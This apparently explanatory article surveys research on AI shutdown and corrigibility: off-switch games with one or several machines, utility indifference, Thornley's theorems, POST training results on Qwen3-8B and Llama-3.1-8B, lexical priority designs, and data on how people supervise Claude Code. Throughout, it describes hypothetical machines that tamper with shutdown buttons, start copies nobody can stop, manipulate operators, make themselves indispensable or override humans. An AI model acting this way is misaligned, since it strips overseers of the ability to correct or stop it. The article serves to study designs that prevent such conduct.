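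| | Machine asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average reward on the test scenarios rose from near −20 to 8.4. The two models learned to coordinate without exchanging messages, which the experiment was mainly designed to test. But Overman and Bayati had decided in advance which steps were risky, and a question that received oversight always led to a safe step. A real employee gets tired and sometimes approves the wrong thing. The 3.9% could also become a burden where danger is rare, because if only one step in a hundred were risky, about four questions in five would be unnecessary.

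### Machines that wait alone but not together

Suppose the shop has two assistants, and one employee holds the switch for both. Agrawal and colleagues model this as a game in which the machines each choose, at the same time, to act, wait or switch themselves off. The outcome is worth u₁ if only machine 1's action goes ahead, u₂ if only machine 2's does, and f(u₁, u₂) if both do. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the machines may have different beliefs about u₁ and u₂. The human knows both values and makes a noisily rational choice among the options the machines leave her.

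When one machine is off, the other faces the original off-switch game. A machine is *individually corrigible* if, in that game, it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. The pair is *group corrigible* if it is a Nash equilibrium for both machines to wait and if, in every equilibrium, neither machine would do better by acting or switching off than by waiting. Agrawal and colleagues consider only *pure* equilibria, in which no player randomises.

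Individually corrigible machines are also group corrigible if the combined worth of their actions is the sum of the individual worths, f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. Suppose two unrelated refunds are worth 4 and −6, and the employee has β = 2. If both assistants wait, she can approve neither refund, only the good one, only the bad one, or both. The total probability that she approves the good one is 88%, the same as if she had considered it alone, because her choice among the four options works like two separate choices.

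The other machine therefore adds the same amount to a machine's payoff whether that machine acts, waits or switches off. If waiting was best without the other machine, it still is. The proof works for any number of machines and any shape of belief. If waiting is strictly best for each machine alone, the only pure equilibrium for the group is for all of them to wait.

Outside the additive case, what matters is how much a machine's action changes the outcome, given what the other machine does. Suppose machine 2 acts. If machine 1 waits, the human chooses between u₂ and f(u₁, u₂), so machine 1 is in effect playing the one-machine game with an action worth

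z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

Agrawal and colleagues call z the *marginal contribution*. With a normal belief, machine 1 waits if z meets the one-machine threshold, meaning that the absolute value of z's mean is at most z's variance divided by 2β.

For example, let β and the variance of u₁ both be 1, so the threshold is 0.5. A machine that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits when it is alone. If running both actions brings an extra 0.15, its action adds 0.55 on average when the other machine acts, so it overrides the human.

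### Two advertising campaigns

In the paper's main example, each machine controls an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each machine is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other. Its beliefs are normal with a variance of 1, and with means of 0.48 for its own campaign and −0.48 for the other's. The manager's β is 1. Each cell gives the payoffs that machine 1 and machine 2 expect, in that order:

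| | Machine 2 acts | Machine 2 waits | Machine 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Machine 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Machine 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each machine would wait if the other were off, because its expected payoff would be 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. But both waiting isn't an equilibrium, because machine 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Machine 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Machine 1 keeps acting, since waiting would now lower its expected payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. Both acting is the only pure equilibrium, although each machine's expected payoff is much lower than if both waited.

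If the machine waits, the manager could choose to run only the other campaign, which the machine expects to lose money. Acting removes that option.

This result depends on the manager making mistakes. A rational manager would pick the best option available, so leaving her more options could never lower the payoff, however the values combine and whatever the machines believe. In Agrawal and colleagues' example, the machines are also certain of the values, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

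A manager may also have to be more reliable with two machines than with one. When machine 1 is the only machine, it waits for any manager with β up to about 1.04. A manager at that limit misjudges a difference of 1 about 28% of the time. If machine 2 acts, machine 1's marginal contribution is 0.4(u₁ − u₂), with a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. Machine 1 then waits only if β is at most about 0.42, an error rate of 8% for the same difference. The limit is lower because the shared budget reduces how much the manager's decision about campaign 1 can affect the outcome, and a noisily rational human makes more mistakes about small differences.

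### How far the group result reaches

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge rather than robust" because even slight departures from it can break the result. Slight departures do so only for machines already close to their threshold. In the example with the extra 0.15, a machine that expects its action to be worth 0.3 has a marginal contribution of 0.45 and still waits. Agrawal and colleagues also report the same kind of failure with many other ways of combining values, including maximums and minimums, but leave those plots to a longer version of the paper.

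For some beliefs, it is an equilibrium for both machines to wait and also for both to act, and which one occurs depends on what each machine expects the other to do. An earlier version of the paper illustrates this with two countries whose cyber-defence systems detect the same threat. If both systems wait, the countries coordinate and each gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. A system that waits while the other acts gets 2, so each has a reason to act if it expects the other to. This example doesn't fit the paper's framework, because the countries don't share a payoff.

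Apart from the additive theorem, the analysis covers two machines and mostly normal beliefs. It considers only pure equilibria, which don't exist for some beliefs. The machines know each other's beliefs, move simultaneously and cannot communicate. If one machine could move first and visibly wait, the other might have less reason to act, though Agrawal and colleagues haven't tested this. They cite one earlier study of the problem, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, and describe its results as two simpler special cases. In one, two machines have two actions each and identical beliefs. In the other, an attacking machine that doesn't know about the human faces a defending machine.

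Agrawal and colleagues suggest that designers either divide work so that the combined value of the machines' actions is close to the sum of their separate values, or reward machines for waiting together. Giving the two campaigns separate budgets would achieve the first, as long as the campaigns didn't compete for the same customers. A reward for waiting needs more care, because a machine that earns it for every question has a reason to ask unnecessary ones.

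## Designs that protect shutdown without relying on uncertainty

A machine that defers to a human because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it becomes sure, or once it thinks the human is likely to be wrong. Several researchers have looked for designs in which shutdown works whatever the machine believes about the human. One approach is to deny the machine any means of resisting. *The Shutdown Problem*, an essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, argues that this would be difficult and would mean giving up the large benefits of machines with web access, robot limbs and an understanding of the wider world. Most designs therefore try to remove the machine's motive for resisting.

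### What it means to control shutdown

Carey and Everitt call a machine *shutdown instructable* if it meets their three conditions for guaranteeing the human an expected utility of at least 0. With U for her utility, the conditions in symbols are:

- Obedience: Pr(the machine shuts down | do(she requests it)) = 1. The "do" means that the modeller sets the request by hand.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, she requests shutdown whenever E[U | what she knows] is below E[U if the machine shuts down | what she knows].
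- Caution: E[U if the machine shuts down] ≥ 0.

A chatbot that stops on command but talks users out of giving the command is obedient without being shutdown instructable. In a weaker version of instructability, the machine obeys every request the human actually makes but might ignore requests she could have made. Suppose the refund assistant works so well that the employee never has a reason to stop it, but it would ignore her if she tried. This does her no harm until something changes and she needs to stop it.

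*Shutdown alignment* requires a machine to shut down whenever that would be better for the human, given what she knows, whether or not she asks it to. If the machine is also cautious, her expected utility is again at least 0. Every instructable machine is aligned, but the converse is false. For example, the chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks is not instructable, but it is aligned because it still shuts down whenever that would be better for her.

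The fourth property, *non-obstruction*, is defined for a list of possible changes in the human's values, each with a matching change in how she behaves. The machine is non-obstructive if, after any of these changes, she would do at least as well with its policy as she would if it shut down. The manipulative chatbot fails this test because, if the user came to care only about being obeyed, its policy would give her −1, while shutdown would give her 0.

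Carey and Everitt prove that a machine is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human as vigilant as before. This justifies the strict definition of obedience, because a machine that would ignore even one hypothetical request could obstruct the human if she changed her mind.

Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so a machine can satisfy it by making itself indispensable. Suppose the refund assistant stores the shop's records in a form that only it can read. The shop then loses 5 if the assistant keeps running and 20 if it is shut down. A vigilant employee leaves it on, though it would shut down if she told it to. She does better than she would under shutdown, but her utility is still negative.

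These definitions lead to a direct design, which Carey and Everitt call constrained optimisation. The machine can maximise any reward, but only with policies that meet all three conditions of instructability, so the result is instructable by definition if such a policy exists. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. If designers could write that down, they could give it to the machine as its goal and would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest that partial methods, such as training machines to explain their plans or to prefer actions with small or reversible effects, might come close enough.

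### Compensating the machine for a shutdown

*Utility indifference*, one of the methods that Soares and colleagues examined in 2015, pays the machine for what it loses by shutting down. Suppose the assistant expects 100 points from a day's work if nobody presses the button, and gets 10 points for shutting down after a press. It would gain by disabling the button. The designers therefore add a compensating term to its reward after a press:

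f = E[task reward | no press] − E[shutdown reward | press].

Here f is 90. If the employee presses with probability p, the assistant's expected total is (1 − p) × 100 + p × (10 + 90) = 100 points, so it gains nothing by changing p. Once she has pressed, the compensation is fixed, so the assistant gets the most points by shutting down.

The total always equals E[task reward | no press]. Before any press, the machine therefore plans as though nobody will ever press the button. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the expected reward by 1 point, the machine leaves it broken. If starting a copy of itself that nobody can switch off would raise the expected reward to 105, it starts the copy.

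The formula also encourages gambling. Suppose a faster way of handling claims earns 110 points half the time and otherwise causes such a mess that the employee presses the button. The assistant's compensation after a press is based only on cases where she doesn't press, so the fast method counts as worth 110 points. The assistant therefore prefers it to the ordinary method, which is worth 100.

*Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the observation that nobody pressed with an intervention. The machine maximises

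E[task reward | do(no press)] + E[shutdown reward | do(press)].

The assistant now has to plan for both cases without trying to make either more likely. The first term counts the messy days, even though the employee would have pressed the button on those days. If a messy day is worth 20 points when the assistant keeps running, the fast method averages 65 points, so the assistant uses the ordinary method. The second term gives the assistant a reason to avoid starting copies that can't be stopped.

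But the machine still has no reason to help the human make the right request. In an example by Carey and Everitt, the machine gets a small extra reward for manipulating its operator, who then sometimes fails to request shutdown when she should. Each failure gives her a utility of −4. Machines built on either kind of indifference manipulate her and then obey her. Her average utility is −1/4, below the 0 she would get from shutdown. Carey and Everitt's proofs that both methods work assume, among other conditions, that an indifferent machine leaves the human vigilant.

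*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) applies the same idea to machines that make a series of decisions. Suppose the employee always stops the assistant when it handles large claims. An assistant that learns from its rewards might learn to avoid large claims, or to avoid the employee. Safe interruptibility is meant to keep interruptions from creating such incentives. Like the other indifference methods, it gives the machine no reason to make sure people interrupt it at the right times.

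### Why a useful machine cares about its button

Thornley proved in 2024 that the difficulty extends beyond particular reward functions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates Thornley's first theorem, which concerns a machine that can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. The machine will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

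The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine predicts what it would go on to do, and what would result, both with and without a press.
2. Each of its three actions gives a different mixture of these two prospects.
3. It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, so it compares only the mixtures.
4. A mixture with a higher probability of the preferred prospect is better, so it chooses the action that makes that prospect most likely.

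Suppose the assistant values a day's work at 100 and a day with a shutdown at 10. If it leaves the button alone, the probability of a press is 20% and the day's expected value is 82. If it tampers with the button, the probability falls to 1% and the expected value rises to 99.1. The theorem also applies to machines that do not maximise expected utility, because it assumes only weaker conditions, including that preferences are transitive and do not depend on what other options are available.

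Designers cannot reliably avoid the problem by making the two prospects exactly equal in value. Thornley's second theorem, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, is that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one prospect to the other. Suppose the assistant is exactly indifferent between stopping at noon after 40 good refunds and working until six for 60. It prefers 61 refunds by six to 60, so it must also prefer 61 by six to stopping at noon. One extra refund therefore gives it a reason to protect itself from the button. Thornley also observes that a machine may give something up now so that it can manipulate the button later.

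Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes what a machine does before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request could change the machine's behaviour, as it does with his dog, which would rather eat the things it finds on walks but drops them when he tells it to. The request could be evidence that carrying on would be harmful. A machine that cares about human preferences may also dislike defying a request, even if it wouldn't mind tampering with a shutdown button when nobody has asked for anything.

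The first of these effects rests on the same argument from uncertainty, which fails if the machine's beliefs are wrong or it expects the human to be mistaken. The second assumes that the machine already cares about being told to stop. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train a machine to be averse to manipulating its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that a machine can fall well short of perfect alignment and still not ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe. This seems plausible for many machines, but people most need the button for those whose training went badly wrong. A machine that foresees a shutdown request can also disable the button beforehand.

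### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

The argument about the extra refund assumes that the machine can rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley proposes dropping that assumption. The employee who couldn't compare 2 units of cash with 3 units of goodwill would probably still be undecided if someone added a tenth of a unit of cash. This kind of lack of preference, unlike exact indifference, can persist after a small improvement to either option.

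*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training machines to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A *trajectory* is everything the machine does and everything that happens until it shuts down. A POST assistant prefers 60 good refunds to 50 when both trajectories end at six o'clock, and 40 to 30 when both end at noon. It has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends at six.

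Real machines choose between actions whose results are uncertain, so they need a rule for those cases too. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply *Neutrality+*, which means that the machine maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The refund assistant might face this choice:

| | Good refunds if it shuts down at noon | Good refunds if it shuts down at six | Probability of shutdown at noon |
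|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 30 | 50% |
| Spend time disabling the button | 9 | 29 | 1% |

An ordinary assistant disables the button because it expects 28.8 refunds if it does and 20 if it doesn't. A neutral assistant ignores the last column. It leaves the button alone because disabling it would lose one refund at either length. This works even if the assistant is certain about what the employee wants or thinks she has poor judgment.

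The same reasoning answers the worry that a machine with no preference between lengths might try to get itself shut down. Thornley argues that an advanced machine of this kind won't spend resources to shift probability toward shorter or longer lengths.

It is harder to ensure that the machine builds only *subagents* (other machines that work for it) that people can also shut down. A neutral machine has no preference for such subagents. But it wouldn't use resources to hide subagents that people can't shut down in order to avoid an early shutdown, so people would be more likely to notice them.

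### Training a machine to be neutral

Thornley and his co-authors train for POST with a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The machine plays a series of short games and gets less reward each time it repeats a game length. It can't tell which game in the series it is playing, so it can't alternate between lengths. It gets the most reward by choosing the length at random and then doing as well as possible within that length.

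*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) tests simple learners on small grids, where they collect coins and can move onto a button that delays shutdown and so lengthens the game. The paper scores them on two measures. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the game lengths a learner chooses, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90/10 split scores about 0.47. *Usefulness* is the number of coins collected as a share of the most possible for the chosen length, averaged over the lengths the learner chooses. A learner that chooses short and long games equally often, and collects three of four available coins in short games and all of them in long ones, scores 0.875. The learners became both useful and neutral.

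Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. Cullen and colleagues also put the language models in an unfamiliar setting, where they could pay to influence when a shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

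| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing the shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row is more impressive than the first. After training, influencing the shutdown was almost never the models' most likely choice, but Qwen still gave something up to do it nearly a third of the time, which a fully neutral machine would never do. The results are encouraging for a first test of whether the training carries over to new situations, but nobody could rely on models like these not to interfere with their shutdown.

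### The work a neutral machine gives up

Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it imposes a high *safety tax*, meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. He compares a neutral machine to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for not paying his taxes, he would be better off having kept the money. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral machine similarly ignores that its actions can give it more time to do useful work.

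His example is a grid in which the game lasts two steps unless the machine uses the button, which adds three more. The machine can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. A conventional machine always extends the game and collects two. A neutral machine chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral machine would average only 50.5. Both machines would still get the highest possible score for usefulness, because each game is scored only against others of the same length. So the gains of 11% and 18% don't answer Thorstad's objection. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

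The grid example is less damaging than it looks because the extra coins come from delaying a shutdown, which the design is supposed to prevent. If the employee wants the assistant to keep working, she can leave the button alone. The loss matters more when a machine has to act to stay in working order. A delivery robot that treated a flat battery as the end of its trajectory might have no reason to recharge. Designers could instead count only a button press as the end. A flat battery would then leave the robot in a long, unproductive trajectory, so it would have a reason to recharge but still no reason to protect itself from the button.

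### Putting shutdown before everything else

Benavoli and colleagues keep the machine's preferences complete but change their structure. In their model, each option has two parts: whether the machine shuts down, and what it does about its task. They require that the machine never block a shutdown the human has ordered and never cause one she hasn't. The value of each part must also not depend on the other.

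The last requirement implies that total utility is the sum of a shutdown value and a task value. The shutdown value has to depend on what the human ordered. If it were fixed, a machine that got more for staying on would block an ordered shutdown, and one that got more for being off would shut itself down when nobody asked. The simplest solution is a bonus γ for doing whatever the human said about shutdown.

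A machine could learn this bonus from examples of human choices, but only if each example recorded what the human had ordered. Otherwise it would learn whether people generally prefer it on or off, and would act on that preference. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the bonus in and letting the machine learn only the value of tasks.

The bonus has to be larger than any possible difference in the value of the tasks. For the refund assistant, a claim can be worth anything from −6 to 4, so a bonus of 11 is enough for a single claim. With a hundred claims, the possible difference grows to 1,000, and the bonus has to be larger than that. No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the assistant could no longer tell a good refund from a bad one, because infinity plus 4 equals infinity minus 6.

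One design gives compliance with a shutdown order *lexical priority* over the machine's tasks. The machine first compares options by whether they comply with the order, and compares their task values only if there is a tie. No amount of task value can then outweigh compliance, but the machine can still rank its tasks. Economists call such preferences *non-Archimedean* because one good is in effect infinitely more important than another.

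The second layer can be an ordinary assistance game, in which the machine waits if it is unsure about the task. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human's mistakes affect only this layer, since a shutdown order is simple enough for her to get right. This assumption is doubtful for a tired employee, who might press the button because she has misunderstood a claim. The machine would obey, and she would go without its help until she switched it back on.

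In this model, the human gives her order before the machine acts, so the model doesn't cover a machine that tampers with the button in advance to stop a later order from reaching it. Thornley's first theorem describes this kind of behaviour. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the role of time. Agrawal and colleagues mention another design with lexically ordered objectives, by Nayebi (2025), which includes proofs for games with many steps where the players see only part of the situation.

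### When a tiny chance decides everything

Strict priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot whose top rule is not to kill. Driving always carries a small risk of killing someone, so the robot refuses to drive out for a coffee. They argue that a shutdown order is easier to handle than such a rule because it is clear and its consequences are predictable. Designers only need to ensure that the machine can stop safely, as an autopilot can when a qualified pilot is there to take over.

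This reply deals with vague orders and dangerous shutdowns, but it doesn't solve the problem of small probabilities. Suppose the assistant can use either of two programs. The better one would earn 50 more, but it raises the chance that a stop signal gets lost from one in a billion to two in a billion. If the assistant ranks programs first by the probability that it will comply, it has to choose the worse one. Almost everything it does will change that probability slightly, so its task would hardly ever influence its choices. It might spend all its time making compliance slightly more likely, for example by installing spare stop buttons.

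A finite bonus avoids this. With a bonus of 1,001 for a hundred claims, an extra one-in-a-billion chance is worth only about 0.000001 units, so the assistant picks the better program. But it would also accept an extra 1% chance of failing to shut down in return for about 10 units of task value. A larger bonus makes that trade less attractive but makes tiny chances matter more. The designer still has to decide how much risk of a failed shutdown to accept for a given amount of work, a decision that strict priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

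Another option is to ignore any effect on shutdown smaller than one in a million. This works for a single choice, but after a million independent choices that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

The machine could instead give strict priority only to its own response when an order arrives, and ignore anything that might happen to the order on the way. Its task would then matter again, but it would have no reason to keep the button working. A design with ordered objectives that runs for many steps faces this problem at every step, particularly if the machine never sees the whole situation. Constrained optimisation faces it too, because it requires obedience and vigilance with probability exactly 1, which perhaps no policy can achieve in practice.

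### Machines that aim to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson's *shutdown-seeking AI* has shutdown as its goal. The machine has no reason to resist the switch, but by Thornley's first theorem it will try to get someone to press it. People would have to keep the switch out of the machine's reach and use shutdown as a reward for finished work. Even then, an assistant might pay one false claim after another until the employee stopped it. Thorstad leaves the rule against causing shutdown out of his own version of the problem, because it may be good for a dangerous machine to encourage people to switch it off. If the machine can achieve its goal only by being switched off, a failure of this kind at least tends to end with the machine off, though possibly after it has done some damage.

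### What each design assumes about the human

In the off-switch game, the machine overrides a human who makes too many mistakes. The other designs aim to make the machine shut down even when the order is a mistake. The human's rationality still matters for her safety, because a working switch protects her only if she uses it when she should.

| Design | What the machine's compliance assumes about her rationality | What she must do for the switch to protect her |
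|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | She errs rarely enough, given how uncertain the machine is | Stop harmful actions more reliably than the machine would |
| Constrained optimisation | Nothing | Request shutdown whenever she should; the machine has to ensure that she does |
| Utility and causal indifference | Nothing | Stay vigilant, although the machine has no reason to keep her informed |
| Safe interruptibility | Nothing | Interrupt at the right times |
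| Preferences only between same-length trajectories | Nothing | Press when she should, and not cut useful work short too often |
| Lexical priority | Nothing for a direct order; the version with waiting assumes that she errs only about tasks | Give the right shutdown order |
| Shutdown-seeking | Nothing | Keep control of the switch and not let the machine provoke her into rewarding bad behaviour |

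## How well people and present systems fit the assumptions

In the off-switch game, whether the machine waits depends on how often it expects the human to make mistakes. Researchers have compared the usual model of human error with data from thousands of people. Other evidence comes from records of how users supervise software agents and from one assistance game large enough to test with human players.

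### Are mistakes random?

The noisily rational human has a single error parameter, β, for all her choices. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used 93,460 choices to test models that have the same logistic curve. The 4,900 people they recruited online each played 20 games drawn from a pool of 2,416. In every game, the player picked one of two rows, another participant picked one of two columns, and the two choices determined what each was paid. Players got no feedback between games.

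Zhu and colleagues also trained a neural network on these choices and used its accuracy as a benchmark. A model scores 0% if it predicts no better than random guessing and 100% if it does as well as the network:

| Model of the players | Score |
|---|---|
| Rational, with correct expectations about each other (Nash equilibrium) | 22% |
| Fixed noise, one step of reasoning about the other player, aversion to risk | 82% |
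| Noise that varies from game to game, two steps of reasoning, aversion to risk | 96% |

The rise from 22% to 82% is only partly due to noise, because the second model also assumes that players dislike risk and think only one step ahead. A model with fixed noise does fairly well, but Zhu and colleagues had to let the noise depend on the game to get close to the network's performance. In complicated games, the same difference in expected payoff influenced people's choices less.

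This matters for the refund assistant, which overrides an employee who is right less than about 61% of the time. Suppose she is right about 75% of simple claims and 55% of complicated ones, and the two kinds are equally common. An assistant that knows only her average, 65%, always waits and earns 1.19 per claim. One that knows both figures waits on simple claims, where waiting is worth 1.65, and pays complicated ones without asking, which is worth 1.0. It averages about 1.33. A more accurate model of the employee therefore makes the assistant override her more, and it does so on the claims that are hardest to judge. (The example assumes that the assistant's own belief is equally good for both kinds of claim, which is generous to the assistant.)

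Designers could try to predict β from features of the decision. Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from features of the games and tested it in a second experiment. People took longer over games with a higher index and felt less certain about them, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. Because the index measures only complexity, it doesn't show whether people keep more control when more is at stake. The study also compared games rather than people, so it provides little evidence about how much one employee differs from another.

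A good fit doesn't prove that people maximise a utility function and sometimes make mistakes. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) considers people whose choices fit rational choice only approximately but fit some other rule perfectly. It discusses whether to treat them as faithful followers of that rule or as noisy maximisers, but offers little hope of a general answer. The two readings can lead a machine to different decisions. If the employee always picks the first acceptable remedy on her screen, an assistant that assumes random mistakes will conclude that she likes whatever the software lists first.

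### The price of a wrong model

*Human irrationality* (2021) measures the damage from this kind of mistake in simulations, including a driving task. One simulated human is *myopic*, meaning she gives too little weight to later results. A learner that assumed random noise inferred her rewards much less accurately than one that knew about the myopia. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough for a large improvement, even without knowing its exact strength.

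Ghosal and Zurek (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, criticise giving β a default value. They found that overestimating people's rationality could make the learner's inferences much worse, because the learner then takes their mistakes for preferences. Fitting β to human data helped even when people's errors were systematic rather than random. The best kind of evidence also depended on how well the human acted. When she acted very poorly, the learner got more information from asking her to compare two options than from watching her perform the task.

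*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It finds that, under certain assumptions, every improvement in the model of the human improves the learned reward, and it reports the same pattern with a bias taken from real people's demonstrations. But a better learned reward doesn't guarantee that the machine will wait more often, as the refund example shows.

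Noisy rationality also assumes that the human knows what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the human chooses noisily according to her current estimates of each action's value, and those estimates improve. The total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks towards zero. A new employee in her first week of handling refunds might fit this description.

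But practice doesn't always help. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses the choices of 221 people in an older experiment on weighing evidence and finds negligible differences between the first and last thirds of the trials.

Developers make the same assumption about human error when they train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard method uses one fixed noise level for all comparisons. The paper proposes adjusting the noise level so that a comparison counts for less when a cognitive bias has probably distorted it.

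### Estimating the operator during the task

A machine could also revise its opinion of the human as they work. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, study *shared control*, in which the human's and the robot's inputs both act on a system at the same moment. "Rationality" here means how many steps ahead the operator reasons about the robot, rather than how often she errs. Their method has two stages:

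1. Before the task, the designers compute a small bank of possible operators. The simplest ignores the robot. The robot's first policy is the best response to her, the next operator responds to that policy, and so on.
2. During the task, the robot compares how the system moved with what each operator in the bank would have caused. It gives recent evidence more weight and turns the errors into probabilities. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all the operators in the bank.

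In simulations without human participants, the estimated probabilities moved closer to the true ones, and the robot's accumulated cost was lower than when it responded only to the most likely operator. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the bank of operator models, so the robot will treat an operator as some mixture of those models even if she behaves like none of them. The two players' inputs are combined and neither can switch the other off, so the results don't show when a robot should let itself be stopped.

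Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, tested a different approach on 140 people. Each participant moved a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size depended on both the participant's movements and the machine's input. The machine could detect the movements but not the circle.

The machine first holds its input constant and records the input the person settles on. It then makes its input depend on hers, so that she can move it in a better direction, and adjusts its estimate towards the point she reaches. In theory, the remaining error in the simplest version halves with each round after the first. The participants' results agreed closely with simulations, and the machine consistently found the best combination of inputs within ten rounds.

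This machine helps the human without estimating her utility. It also depends on her responding well, which was easy here because the experimenters chose the goal and displayed it continuously. An employee weighing cash against goodwill has no displayed goal to guide her. Isa and colleagues name the prescribed goal as a key limitation.

### Do people use the switch?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed figures on how people supervise a working system. It analyses use of Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent for programming. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, much like the machine that waits in the off-switch game. Users can instead turn on full auto-approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time. The study counts interruptions per *turn*, a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes,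 asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same numbers more cautiously, saying that these users don't intervene much more often. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it starts, so they have less need to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may only replace those refusals. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up earlier.

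Many users stop having the machine wait for their approval and keep only the ability to stop it. Anthropic says in a later report, based on about 400,000 sessions, that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Understandably, few people would want to approve every small step for that long. The longest one in a thousand turns also nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

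The pattern was similar among Anthropic's business customers, whose software calls the model directly. People had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. One reason is that a complex task has more steps to approve. So people supervise individual actions less on complex tasks, where their judgement is also less reliable if Zhu and colleagues' results carry over.

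A switch without waiting works best when people can undo what the machine has done. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, are irreversible. But if a task involved 100 actions and each carried this risk independently, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be about 55%. Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which makes most tasks safer than this and some much riskier.

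None of these figures measures over-reliance. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests, but a careful reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were good. To distinguish careful reviewers from people who approve without reading, a researcher would need to know what share of harmful requests each group stops. Anthropic's data also come only from its own products, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the data.

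### The assistance game in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier ones had fewer than 20. It is set in the block-building game Minecraft. The human sees a blueprint of a house, the assistant doesn't, and both can place and break blocks. They share a reward that rises by 1 for each correct change and falls by 1 for each wrong one.

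An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. When the two share a payoff, the assistant does not have this reason to interfere.

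Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on it:

1. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and estimates how likely each type of block is at each position in the finished house.
2. It also predicts what the human will do next.
3. A search tries out possible moves and uses these predictions to estimate the reward, averaged over the possible houses.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it favours the moves the search preferred.

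With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house. The human's building actions fell from 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from about 71% to 80%.

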